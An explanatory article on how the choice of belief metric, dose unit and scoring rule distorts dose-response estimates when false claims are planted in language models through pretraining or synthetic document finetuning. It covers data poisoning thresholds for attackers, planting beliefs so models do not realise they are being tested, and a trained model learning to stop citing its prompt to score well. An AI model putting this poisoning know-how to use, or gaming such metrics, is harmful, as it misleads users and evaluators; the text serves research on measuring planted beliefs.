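# How the choice of belief metric distorts dose-response estimates for false training data

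## What a dose-response estimate for false training data is

A dose-response estimate for false training data relates the amount of false text in a language model's training data to how far the model adopts the falsehood. Researchers train copies of a model on different amounts of text containing a false statement, called the planted claim, and score how far each copy adopts it. The term comes from pharmacology, where the dose is the amount of a drug and the response is the drug's effect on the patient.

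Whether a model seems to believe a false claim can depend more on the test than on the amount of false training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 sentences for each false capital. One of the eight, Google's Gemma-2-9B, then preferred the false capital on 98.6% of direct questions. They also tested the model with a guessing game, in which a fixed rule picks a city from the model's yes-or-no answers. The rule picked the false capital only 13.4% of the time. For the same trained model, 1,000 sentences were therefore plenty when measured by direct questions but far too few when measured by the game.

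A test of this kind is a belief metric. "Belief" is shorthand for how a model behaves or represents a claim, and implies nothing about a mental state. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a model that believes a fact as one that behaves as if it does. But a model can behave that way in one situation and not in another. The Alignment Forum post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* calls metrics the core problem of the whole field because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a clear-cut belief.

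### How a model picks up a false claim

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training runs through a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

When the model trains on the sentence about Berlin, the adjustment makes "Berlin" a little more probable after "The capital of France is". The formula doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. The amount of false text matters because each adjustment is small and the planted claim competes with everything else the model has learned about France. The model uses the same weights for other prompts about France, so "Berlin" may turn up in its answers to those too, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

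Researchers run such experiments in three settings. The first is pretraining, the initial stage in which a model starts from random weights and learns from a vast body of mostly web text. Researchers mix the false documents into this text, which also includes true statements on the same subject. This setting comes closest to the real-world worry about false web pages, but it is expensive because every dose needs its own pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Tian and Rizoiu discuss, planted false documents at this stage.

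Tian and Rizoiu used continued pretraining, which trains a finished model further with the same loss. Their models had already learned the capital of France, and in the runs on small Qwen models, the training text still included 465 true statements per country alongside the false ones.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat the planted claim as true. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025), researchers first describe a world in which the claim holds. A language model then generates a list of document types (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers put a marker in front of every document, add an equal number of ordinary web pages, and train a chat model on the mixture. The marker and the web pages are meant to keep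 the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

SDF is not sharply separated from continued pretraining, since both use the same kind of loss. It also overlaps with earlier stages of training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several projects that mixed synthetic documents into pretraining or into a middle stage of training. Recipes also vary within SDF. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research, in its post *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, reports dropping the marker, and in some experiments the web pages, because its models could recall a claim when asked but ignored it while working on a task. Twenty million tokens is therefore a different treatment under each recipe.

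### Units of dose

Dose is the amount of false text in training, and researchers measure it in documents, exposures, tokens or as a share of the training data. If a run of 10 million tokens includes three passes over 100 different false documents of 500 tokens each, the dose is 100 documents, 300 exposures, 150,000 tokens or 1.5% of the data. Replacing the three passes with one pass over 300 different documents of the same length would triple the document count and leave the other three measures unchanged. Adding ordinary text until the run reaches 20 million tokens would change only the share, which would fall to 0.75%.

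Real experiments differ by these same conversions. The table compares the capital sentences and two SDF recipes with *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which used SDF to present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) as compatible with good behaviour.

| Experiment | Planted texts | Tokens per text | Passes | Planted tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Rizoiu, small Qwen models | 1,000 sentences per claim | 8–20 | 3 | roughly 24,000–60,000 per claim |
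| Slocum and colleagues, main runs | 40,000 documents | about 500 | 1 | about 20 million |
| *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, standard run | about 9,600 documents | about 2,100 | 1 | about 20.5 million |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | about 56,000 documents | about 3,600 | 1 | about 200 million |

Slocum and colleagues' dose was four times Apollo's when measured in documents but practically the same when measured in tokens. *Shallow Beliefs* used 1.4 times as many documents as Slocum and colleagues and ten times as many tokens.

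A dose stated as a share of training tokens can cover all the false claims together or just one. In the small Qwen runs, sentences stating eleven false capitals made up about 35% of the training tokens, so each claim accounted for a little over 3%.

None of the four units measures variety. The 1,000 capital sentences came from five templates, so they are closer to five sentences repeated many times than to 1,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by holding the number of training steps fixed and cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to as few as 2,000. Plausible claims took hold about as well as before, but for one implausible claim the score on open-ended questions dropped from 80% to 50%. They also kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts had generated them. More variety hardly changed the scores on direct questions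 but greatly raised the scores on tests of wider reasoning. A dose stated as "40,000 documents" can therefore be adequate for predicting one metric but nearly useless for another.

### The parts of a dose-response curve

The response is the score on a belief metric, such as the percentage of answers that favour the false capital. Plotting it against dose gives the dose-response curve. Pharmacologists often describe an S-shaped curve with the Hill equation, which suits the present purpose too:

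$$R(d) = B + (C - B)\,\frac{d^{h}}{d^{h} + \text{ED50}^{h}}$$

Here $d$ is the dose and $R(d)$ is the response. $B$ is the baseline, the score with no false text. It need not be zero. For example, the unmodified Llama model of Slocum and colleagues already favored many false accounts of events from after its training data ended, because those accounts sounded likely. $C$ is the ceiling, the score at which more false text has no further effect. ED50 is the dose at which the score is halfway from baseline to ceiling.

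The exponent $h$ sets the slope of the curve. Raising the response from 10% to 90% of its full range takes an 81-fold increase in dose when $h = 1$, but only a threefold increase when $h = 4$. Slocum and colleagues tested 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, so each step was a four- or fivefold increase. A steep curve could make nearly all of its rise between two neighbouring doses, and a researcher would learn only that the rise happened somewhere between them.

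A threshold is the dose at which adoption begins or passes a stated level. Unlike the slope or the ceiling, it depends on which level the researcher decides to count as adoption. Suppose two metrics on the same models share a baseline of 2% and an ED50 of 200 documents, but the first has a ceiling of 100% and the second a ceiling of 22%. At 200 documents, the first is at 51% and the second at 12%. If the researcher defines adoption as half of all answers, the threshold is just under 200 documents on the first metric, while the second doesn't reach that level at any dose. If a study reported the ED50s without the ceilings, these two results would look identical.

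The equation separates the quantities, but a given model may not follow it. Slocum and colleagues tested four doses, and Tian and Rizoiu compared at most three per model in their game, which is too few to estimate a curve with four unknowns reliably. A metric can also reach its ceiling at or below the lowest dose tested. Gemma-2-9B favoured the false capital on every direct question at 128 sentences per claim, the lowest dose it received, so its threshold on that metric is somewhere below 128.

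### Why the comparison needs a truthful control

Further training changes a model even when all the training data is true. The style of its answers shifts, and it loses some of what it had learned. Comparing the model before and after training on false data mixes these effects with the effect of the falsehood.

A matched truthful control isolates the effect of the falsehood. The control is a model trained in the same way on the same amount of text, with the true statement in place of the false one. Tian and Rizoiu kept the number of sentences, their positions, the templates, the schedule and the random seed the same in both models, and changed only the capital. The match is slightly imperfect because city names differ in their number of tokens. The effect at dose $d$ is the false-trained model's score minus the control's score at that dose. In the game, Gemma's false-trained model picked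 the card with the false capital 13.4% of the time and its control did so 3.1% of the time, so false training accounts for 10.3 percentage points.

The correction can be far larger than that. Tian and Rizoiu also tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, before and after training on false capitals. Accuracy fell by 4.39 points, but it also fell by 4.08 points in the truthful control, leaving a difference of 0.31 points that chance could explain. In a second pair of runs, with a planted claim about the spleen, the same correction reduced a loss of 8 points to 0.2.

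A single truthful control model can't show how much disagreement is due to false training data, because two truthful models also disagree when their seeds differ. For some of the capital experiments, Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second truthful model with another seed to see how much disagreement arises without false data.

SDF studies need the same protection. Apollo Research found that 2–10% of the responses from one of its SDF models, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish, and a follow-up check on some of its models showed losses on standard capability tests. If a metric requires working code and the model writes broken code, a low score may be weak evidence about belief in the planted claim. Slocum and colleagues mostly compared their SDF models with the unmodified model. That comparison shows that training changed the answers, but not how much of that change training on truthful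 documents would also have produced.

### Recall metrics and use metrics

A recall metric measures whether a model gives the planted claim when prompted for it, by completion, direct question or multiple choice. A use metric scores a task, inference or decision whose result depends on the claim, without asking for it. For example, Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Asking the model for the right oven temperature tests recall. Asking it to write the software for a smart oven tests use, and so does asking it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Use tests are harder because the model has to bring up the claim unprompted, see that it bears on the task, and carry it through the remaining steps. A failure at any of these points lowers the score, even if the model would state the claim on request.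 Apollo Research found such a gap, with good recall but unchanged behaviour. The reverse can also happen, where a claim influences a model's decisions while its direct answers remain correct.

### Who relies on thresholds

People who filter training data want to know how much falsehood they can leave in, because no filter catches everything. They use the threshold as a tolerance, so overestimating it is the dangerous mistake. A recall metric can still overestimate it if decisions can shift before the direct answer does, even though in the capital experiments the recall metric responded at lower doses than the game did.

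People who assess attacks want to know how much text an attacker would have to place, so the unit of dose matters to them as much as the belief metric. A threshold of 1.5% is 150,000 tokens in a run of 10 million, but 150 billion in a training set of 10 trillion, which would put the attack out of reach of almost anyone. If the threshold is instead a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the run, the same experiment suggests that an attacker would need only about 150,000 tokens even for the larger training set.

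The third group plants false beliefs on purpose, for safety tests. Sutradhar and Roger explain that a model that can tell it is being evaluated may behave well only because of that, so researchers try to make it believe that it is not in a test. Researchers also plant beliefs to build models with a known fault, so that others can test detection methods on them. Such work needs a dose large enough for the model to act on the claim. The risk here is a threshold that is too low, because a researcher who stops adding documents once the model recites the claim may end up testing a model that never acts on it.

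## The belief metrics in use and how their answers are scored

Suppose researchers have trained a model on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F, and want to know whether the model has adopted the claim. They can have it finish a sentence from the documents, ask it for the temperature, give it a task in which the temperature matters, argue with it, or examine its internal activations. Any of these tests can miss a claim the model has adopted, or falsely detect one it hasn't. The result also depends on scoring rules, such as how to count an answer that mentions both 450°F and the usual 350°F.

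### Asking for the claim

Verbatim completion is the most direct test. The researcher gives the model the start of a sentence from the training documents, such as "Professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to", and checks whether it continues with "450°F". If it does, it has stored the sentence, but its advice about cakes may not have changed. A different continuation is also weak evidence, because a model that has learned the claim may still write "a high temperature".

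A high score can also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested this for model editing methods, which change single facts in a trained model. They edited answers in Llama-3-8B, then asked the model the same question they had used for the edit, first alone and then with a task instruction in front of it. With the instruction, the score dropped by 5.5 to 7 points for four of the five editing methods. For the fifth, GRACE, which keeps new facts in an add-on memory, it dropped from 99.8% to 41.2%.

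The preference margin compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

$$m = \log p(\text{450°F} \mid q) - \log p(\text{350°F} \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question. The margin registers changes that are too small to affect what the model writes. If the probability of 450°F rises from 0.01% to 1% while that of 350°F falls from 95% to 90%, the margin rises from −9.2 to −4.5, but the model still answers 350°F nine times out of ten. This makes the margin useful at low doses, where most other metrics stay near zero. It is also informative before training. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false options before training predicted fairly well how far SDF would later succeed ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most metrics). But a positive margin doesn't mean that the model will give the false answer. If the probability is 2% for 450°F and 1% for 350°F, the margin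 is positive, although the model nearly always writes something else.

The margin can also rise for reasons unrelated to the planted claim. Sutradhar and Roger had models complete a sentence on whether something was real or fictional, and calculated the probability of "real" as a share of the two words' combined probability. For invented things, such as a mineral named orrenite, the share averaged 0.8% in the original model and 34.3% in models after SDF on a single false fact. The models had become more likely to call unfamiliar things real. A researcher who had planted a claim about a new mineral could mistake this general shift for adoption of the claim, unless they also measured the margin on similar claims that the documents never mention.

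In multiple choice, the model picks from answers that the researcher has written. Slocum and colleagues offer one true and one false answer, here 350°F and 450°F. Guessing scores 50% on this test but would rarely produce 450°F on an open question, so the two tests have very different baselines. A model that tends to pick option B will also appear to believe the false claim whenever B is the false answer, so researchers should swap the order. The test can also produce false negatives, because including 350°F as an option may cue the model to recall what it learned before.

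A test can leave out the true answer, 350°F, and offer only 400°F, 425°F, 450°F and 475°F. A high score then shows that the model recognises the planted answer, 450°F, among other false ones, but not that it prefers it to the truth. A model that would still answer 350°F has to pick a wrong option, and it may pick 450°F just because that number was common in its training. This also makes the test more sensitive at low doses. A "none of these" option would let the model reject them all.

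The model answers an open question, such as "What temperature should I bake a cake at?", in its own words, and a second language model, the judge, grades the reply. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger adopted from Slocum and colleagues, the judge reads a description of a world where the claim is true and a description of the real world, without being told which is which. It then labels the reply as consistent with one of them or as ambiguous.

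These descriptions cover more than the temperature. In the false world, bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter, so a judge could count a reply as adoption when the model has learned only the detail about vinegar. A judge might also give credit for "some professionals now recommend 450°F", which reports the claim without endorsing it. Conversely, a model that has adopted the claim may answer that it depends on the recipe, which doesn't show whether the model believes the claim.

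Context Comparison is harder to pass. The model reads full, multi-paragraph descriptions of both worlds, reasons about them, and chooses the correct one. Slocum and colleagues found that open questions and multiple choice gave similar scores, but even SDF models did poorly in Context Comparison on blatantly false claims, such as the one about cake temperature. The test can therefore show whether a model still accepts the false claim when it has a detailed account of the truth in front of it.

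The length of the descriptions also creates problems. A model that would set every oven to 450°F may still reject the false description because of the detail about boiling water. A model may also choose the false description because it looks familiar, since all the training documents derive from it. There is some evidence that style affects the scores. When Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language in the training documents with everyday language, scores dropped most clearly in Context Comparison, where the descriptions are highly technical.

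### Setting tasks that depend on the claim

Slocum and colleagues' metrics for whether a model uses a claim differ in how closely the task relates to the claim. In a downstream task, such as the smart-oven software, the temperature belongs in the model's output. A causal-implications question doesn't mention the claim but is about a direct consequence of it, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation of a quantity that would differ if the claim were true, such as the maintenance budget of bakeries.

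A false positive arises when the task itself hints at the claim. One claim that Slocum and colleagues planted was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. Their downstream task was to improve a trading program, given that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. An untrained model could easily go along with this hint. Sutradhar and Roger used the claim that the Titanic sank in the Pacific, and in one question they asked how its passenger list would differ from that of a transatlantic voyage. The untrained model's score on the same tasks shows how much the hints contribute.

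False negatives are more common the further the task is from the claim. A model asked to write oven software may let the user set the temperature, so the code doesn't show which temperature the model believes is right. A maintenance budget also depends on many other guesses, such as the number of bakeries and the price of an oven. If the hotter ovens add a tenth to the budget but repeated estimates vary by a factor of two, a single estimate is almost no evidence of whether the model believes the claim. The judge then needs the model to mention the temperature in its working.

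### Challenging the model and reading its activations

Tests of resistance measure whether the model keeps to the claim under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had models look for errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models mostly kept to their claims, except for some of the least plausible. Longer reasoning, tested up to 1,200 tokens with Qwen3-32B, had no consistent effect.

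These tests can mislead because a model may give way to anyone who insists, even when it is right. Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models fictional web search results containing the true description, and the models' adherence to the planted claims fell substantially. But search results containing the false description moved the untrained model about as strongly toward the false claims. A low score after such evidence therefore reflects a model's readiness to accept sources more than its belief in the planted claim. Conversely, a model that defends whatever it said last would be scored as a firm believer.

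Results also vary with the form of the challenge. One SDF model used a planted inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text containing that law. In some cases, models also found more errors in a text when told that another model had written it than when told it was their own. Studies that report "robustness to challenge" therefore need to specify which form of challenge they used.

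A linear probe doesn't need an answer at all. It works on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Slocum and colleagues recorded the activations $h$ while Llama processed 200 true and false statements that sorted companies, plants and other things into categories. They then fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

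was high for the true statements and low for the false ones. When they applied the probe to a planted claim, they counted the claim as adopted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

A probe can detect a claim that the model would never state, but it may be responding to something other than truth. On statements in chat form, the same probe gave the planted claims high scores even in a model that had not been trained on them, perhaps because it generalised badly from its multiple-choice training data. Slocum and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, trained probes to distinguish the false claims from the true ones, and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. These probes detected most of the false claims, but they missed every false event dated after the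 model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

The stricter test can produce false negatives, because activations can differ for reasons other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe was probably detecting that difference.

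### Putting the claim in the system prompt

The Alignment Forum post on instilled beliefs proposes a check on the metric itself. The researcher takes a model that hasn't been trained on the claim and puts the claim, such as "cakes bake at 450°F", in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The check assumes that this model is only following its instructions, so a high score means the metric can't distinguish belief from compliance.

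Most metrics fail this standard. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. The prompted model used the claims in causal questions and Fermi estimates. It also used them in downstream tasks, except for the most blatant falsehoods, and scored high on the standard probe for most kinds of claim. A model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on open questions and multiple choice. Scores fell clearly only when the researchers challenged the models.

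I would be a mistake to discard all the other metrics for this reason.

The check detects when a model is only complying with its prompt, but a trained model normally takes the test without the claim in its prompt. If it still writes 450°F into the oven software, it isn't following an instruction and must have got the claim from training. It could still have learned to play a role. Slocum and colleagues tried to produce such role-playing by training a model on chats in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. The model stopped giving the false claims once they removed that prompt, but the experiment tested only one way of learning a role.

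The check also assumes that the prompted model doesn't believe the claim. If belief means behaving as though the claim were true, a model that consistently acts on its prompt does believe it for the length of the conversation. The high score is an error only under a stricter definition, in which belief must also survive a challenge, so it is unsurprising that only the challenges pass. The check is also too easy to pass, since a metric that always returned zero would do so. It doesn't test whether a metric scores high on facts that the model learned in pretraining, as a good metric should.

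The comparison is still worth making because it shows which kinds of model a metric can't distinguish. Slocum and colleagues found one way to distinguish the pretending model from the SDF model without arguing with them: they used situations where the false answer would cause real harm. In those situations, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did for subtle technical falsehoods and false versions of past events. When the claim is in the prompt during the test itself, the model may just be complying, so the check fully applies.

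### Summed and per-token log probabilities

Even with the metric fixed, the scoring rule can move the curve. A preference margin needs a log probability for each answer, and most answers have several tokens. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$, researchers can use the sum or the average per token:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad \bar{S} = \frac{S}{n}$$

The two rules can rank the answers differently only when the answers differ in token count, which "450°F" and "350°F" usually don't. Suppose the false answer is "450°F, as professional bakers recommend", with eight tokens and a sum of −6, and the true answer is "350°F", with three tokens and a sum of −3. The summed margin is −3, which favours the true answer. The averages are −0.75 and −1, so the per-token margin is +0.25, which favours the false answer.

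Summing penalises long answers because every token lowers the total. Averaging favours long answers with a predictable ending because the easy tokens raise the average. In this example, training would have to raise the false answer's sum by 3 to bring the summed margin to zero, but the per-token margin is above zero before any false training. City names often differ in length too, so the same choice arises for claims like Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals.

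### Teacher forcing and the end of the answer

Many editing studies score an answer by its match ratio, the share of its tokens that agree with the target. They also often use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens instead of its own. If the target is "Bake at 450°F" and the model would have begun with "Use a moderate oven", teacher forcing replaces that beginning with "Bake at" and scores what the model predicts next. In free generation, the model continues from its own words, so an early departure from the target can cause later tokens to mismatch too.

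The match ratio gives high partial credit even without teacher forcing. If "450 degrees Fahrenheit" has three tokens, a model that answers "350 degrees Fahrenheit" matches two of them and scores 67% for the true answer.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of these rules on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions drawn at random from their benchmark. The edits replaced the model's errors with correct answers, but the scoring problem is the same for false answers. Each column of the table reports an experiment that changes one rule and keeps the earlier changes.

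| Editing method | Bare question, teacher forcing, match ratio | Task instruction added | Free generation | Judge model instead of match ratio | Answer runs to its natural end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
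| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

Switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered scores by 8 to 38 points. It also changed the order of the methods, with FT-M going from slightly ahead of ROME to 5 points behind it. The effect was much smaller with the bare question, at most 4 points for every method except WISE, which lost 14. No fixed correction can therefore convert a teacher-forced score into a free-generation score.

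The last column gives scores for answers that were allowed to run past the length of the target. For the earlier columns, Yang and colleagues cut each answer off at that length, which hides whatever the model would have written next. Edited models often went on to repeat the answer, add something irrelevant or contradict themselves. One correctly gave "April 1st" as the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, but then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". With the bare question, letting the answer run on reduced FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%, a far larger drop than teacher forcing caused in any of these tests.

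The study's best-known result is a fall from about 96% in earlier evaluations to 38.5%. That fall combines the effects of all four kinds of change, so it doesn't measure the effect of teacher forcing alone. In a dose study, a model could likewise have a high teacher-forced score at a dose where it rarely produces the false answer by itself.

### Answers that name both candidates

A simpler way to grade free answers is to search them for a string such as "450". The search fails when an answer contains both temperatures, as in "Most recipes call for 350°F, but professionals use 450°F". Slocum and colleagues show such an output from a Qwen model, which describes 350°F as common advice in its reasoning and then settles on 450°F.

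Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 mention only 450°F, 40 mention only 350°F, and 30 mention both, of which 20 recommend 450°F. Counting every answer that contains "450" gives a score of 60%. Counting only those that don't also contain "350" gives 30%. Dropping the mixed answers from the total gives 30 out of 70, or 43%. A careful reader would count the 30 answers that mention only 450°F and the 20 mixed answers that recommend it, which gives 50%. Scoring each answer by the first temperature it mentions would misread the sentence about professionals, and scoring by the last would misread "Use 350°F, not 450°F".

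The choice of scoring rule probably affects the shape of the dose-response curve as well as its height. Mixed answers should be rare before training on the false data, when answers are unlikely to include 450°F, and may be rare again after heavy training, when answers no longer include 350°F. If mixed answers are most common at intermediate doses, the rules will disagree most at the doses where researchers look for a threshold.

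### Ambiguous answers and refusals

Slocum and colleagues exclude answers that the judge labels ambiguous, so the score is the share of false answers among the clear ones. This can be very different from the share among all answers. The difference matters most for use metrics. Suppose that of 100 maintenance budgets, 10 reveal an assumption of 450°F (the false value), 2 reveal 350°F and 88 don't reveal any temperature. The score is 83% if the 88 are excluded and 10% if they are included. The higher figure shows which temperature the model uses when it uses one, but not how seldom it uses one.

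Sutradhar and Roger use the same judge prompt as Slocum and colleagues but divide by the total number of fact-question pairs, so the two papers' "Fermi estimate" scores aren't directly comparable.

Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On open questions about events after the model's training data ended, the SDF model of Slocum and colleagues declined to answer 20% of the time and the untrained model 50% of the time. They report scores only for the answers given. If both models favoured the false account in 80% of their answers, training would appear to have had no effect. Scored over all questions, including those they declined, the models would get 64% and 40%, a difference of 24 percentage points. Both rules are valid, since the first measures what the model says when it answers and the second measures how often a user would receive the false account. But training made the model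 more willing to answer, and the first rule leaves that effect out.

### Whether an answer may cite its source

Two of Sutradhar and Roger's curves differ by a single rule about attribution. They wanted one model that would believe any fact in its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't need a new SDF run for every claim. They trained models, chiefly Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, and put the matching fact in a marked field of the system prompt before each document. They then tested the models by asking about a fact from outside the training data, placed in the same field.

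The lenient count includes every response that acts on the fact. The strict count leaves out responses that name the prompt as the source, whether in the answer or in the reasoning before it, because a model that writes "according to the provided facts" is visibly complying with its prompt. Scorers face a similar choice with planted claims when a model attributes 450°F to "recent baking guides" instead of asserting it.

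The strict and lenient scores both rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of training facts. Qwen3-8B's strict score was about 54% after training on 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. The main results give 9% for the original model, 65% after 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger define "belief rate" as the strict score, but the 65% is higher than the 54% they report elsewhere for 100 facts, so it is probably a lenient score. The original model's 9%, however, is close to its strict score of 8% in another of their experiments, where its lenient score was 30%. If the main results do switch from strict to lenient scores, they exaggerate the effect of training.

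The gap was far larger in Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, this model acted on the fact in about 90% of responses, but the strict count never exceeded 20%, so whether the method is judged to work on the larger model depends almost entirely on the scoring rule.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained models to score well on the metric, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. The model earned the reward only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt. In one run, the strict count on new facts rose from 6% to 90%, but the model also drifted from its original behaviour when the prompt contained no fact. Under an earlier reward that allowed indirect references to the prompt, belief reached 95%, but on direct questions 78–93% of the responses scored as belief cited the prompt. In a run with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped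 reasoning and scored 100%.

The final version included ordinary questions in the training to prevent such failures. On false claims from two public datasets, its strict count was at least 74%, up from about 55% before reinforcement learning. Resistance to challenge improved less. The model kept to a fact after two rebuttals in 55% of conversations, up from 47%, and did slightly worse on questions that took the true fact for granted. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the model no longer mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger raise this possibility, and say that training against the metric makes the metric harder to trust.

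They also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they make more likely. At the end of the prompt, the top ten words for the original model included an average of 0.53 words such as "false" or "wrong" when the fact was false, and 0.007 when it was true. After training on the documents, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. This suggests that training changed more than the wording of the answers. But the trained models also reacted less to false statements outside the marked field, where the average fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the drop reflects a weaker response to falsehood in general.

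In one experiment, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, varied the number of documents per fact, and measured both counts. The experiment is not a dose-response study for planted claims, although it resembles one.

| Documents per training fact | Acts on the fact | Acts on the fact and never cites the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
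| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The scores come from 80 other facts, which appeared only in the test prompts. Training on more documents gave the model more practice at following the marked field, but none of the documents in any row were about the tested facts.

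## How one learning curve yields several thresholds

Metrics can give different thresholds even when training has changed only one thing in the model. Take the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and suppose the preference margin depends on the number of documents $d$ as follows:

$$m(d) = -6 + 3\log_{10} d$$

The margin is −6 after one document and rises by 3 with every tenfold increase in dose. If the model always gives one of the two answers, its chance of following the false claim on one occasion is

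$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The numbers are made up, but substituting the first equation into the second gives the Hill equation, a standard dose-response curve. Its baseline is 0, its ceiling is 1, its ED50 is 100 documents and its exponent is about 1.3.

### Four metrics on the same curve

A test of preference between the two answers reaches 50% when $p = 0.5$, where the margin is zero and the dose is 100 documents. For any other metric, the researcher can find the $p$ that gives a score of 50%, convert it to a margin with $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and calculate the dose from $d = 10^{(m+6)/3}$.

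Suppose a researcher draws ten answers and counts the claim as adopted if at least one of them gives 450°F. The probability that none of them does is $(1-p)^{10}$, so the metric reaches 50% when $1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5$. This requires a $p$ of only 6.7%, or a margin of −2.63, which the model reaches at about 13 documents.

An inference may need the claim several times. To budget for a bakery, the model might estimate how much power the ovens draw, how soon they wear out and how much cooling the kitchen needs, and it could revert to 350°F at each step. If all three steps must follow the claim, the score is $p^3$, which reaches 50% at $p = 79.4\%$, or about 281 documents. The score for reciting a five-token string exactly is $p^5$, which reaches 50% at $p = 87.1\%$, or about 432 documents.

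| Metric | Score | Threshold at 50% | Score at 30 documents | Score at 100 | Score at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in at least one of ten samples | $1-(1-p)^{10}$ | 13 | 85% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Preference between two answers | $p$ | 100 | 17% | 50% | 81% |
| Three inference steps that all need the claim | $p^3$ | 281 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 53% |
| Five-token string recited exactly | $p^5$ | 432 | 0.02% | 3.1% | 34% |

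The highest threshold is about 33 times the lowest, although all four metrics were applied to the same models. At 100 documents, researchers could report near-certain adoption or almost none, depending on which metric they used.

In this example the model passes the inference test at a lower dose than the recitation test only because the inference has three steps and the recited string has five tokens. A two-token answer would reach 50% at 197 documents and an eight-step inference at 632, which reverses the order. A string and an inference of the same length would have the same threshold. A study that finds recall at a lower dose than reasoning, or the reverse, therefore needs to rule out that one test just required more correct tokens or steps than the other.

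### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that $p$ is the same for each. Neither is likely to hold exactly.

A model that has written "450°F" early in its answer will probably keep to it. In the extreme case, it follows the claim at every step or at none, so the three-step inference has the same threshold as the preference test, 100 documents. The ten samples can also depend on each other. If the researcher always takes the model's most probable answer, all ten agree and the ten-sample threshold rises from 13 documents to 100. Positive dependence brings the thresholds closer together, so the 33-fold spread is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value for these four metrics.

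Unequal probabilities can raise or lower a threshold. In a string, the later tokens are often easy to predict, since "°" and "F" almost have to follow "450". If one of the five tokens has probability $p$ and the other four have 99% each, the recitation threshold drops from 432 documents to about 107. In an inference, one step can be harder than the rest because nothing in the task brings the claim to mind. If the margin on one of the three steps is lower by 2, the inference threshold rises from 281 documents to about 625.

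These corrections also show how to test the explanation. A researcher who has measured $p$ separately for each token or step can predict the score on the whole task. If the model scores much lower on the inference than predicted, length alone doesn't account for the gap.

### Guessing, ceilings, cut-offs and dose grids

Guessing lowers the dose at which a model's score reaches 50%. On a test that offers four temperatures, all false, a model that follows the claim with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random scores $0.25 + 0.75p$. This score reaches 50% at 59 documents instead of 100. With two options, the score is at least 50% at every dose, including zero. The ED50 avoids this problem because it uses the halfway point between the lowest and highest scores. On the four-option test, that is 62.5%, which the model reaches at 100 documents.

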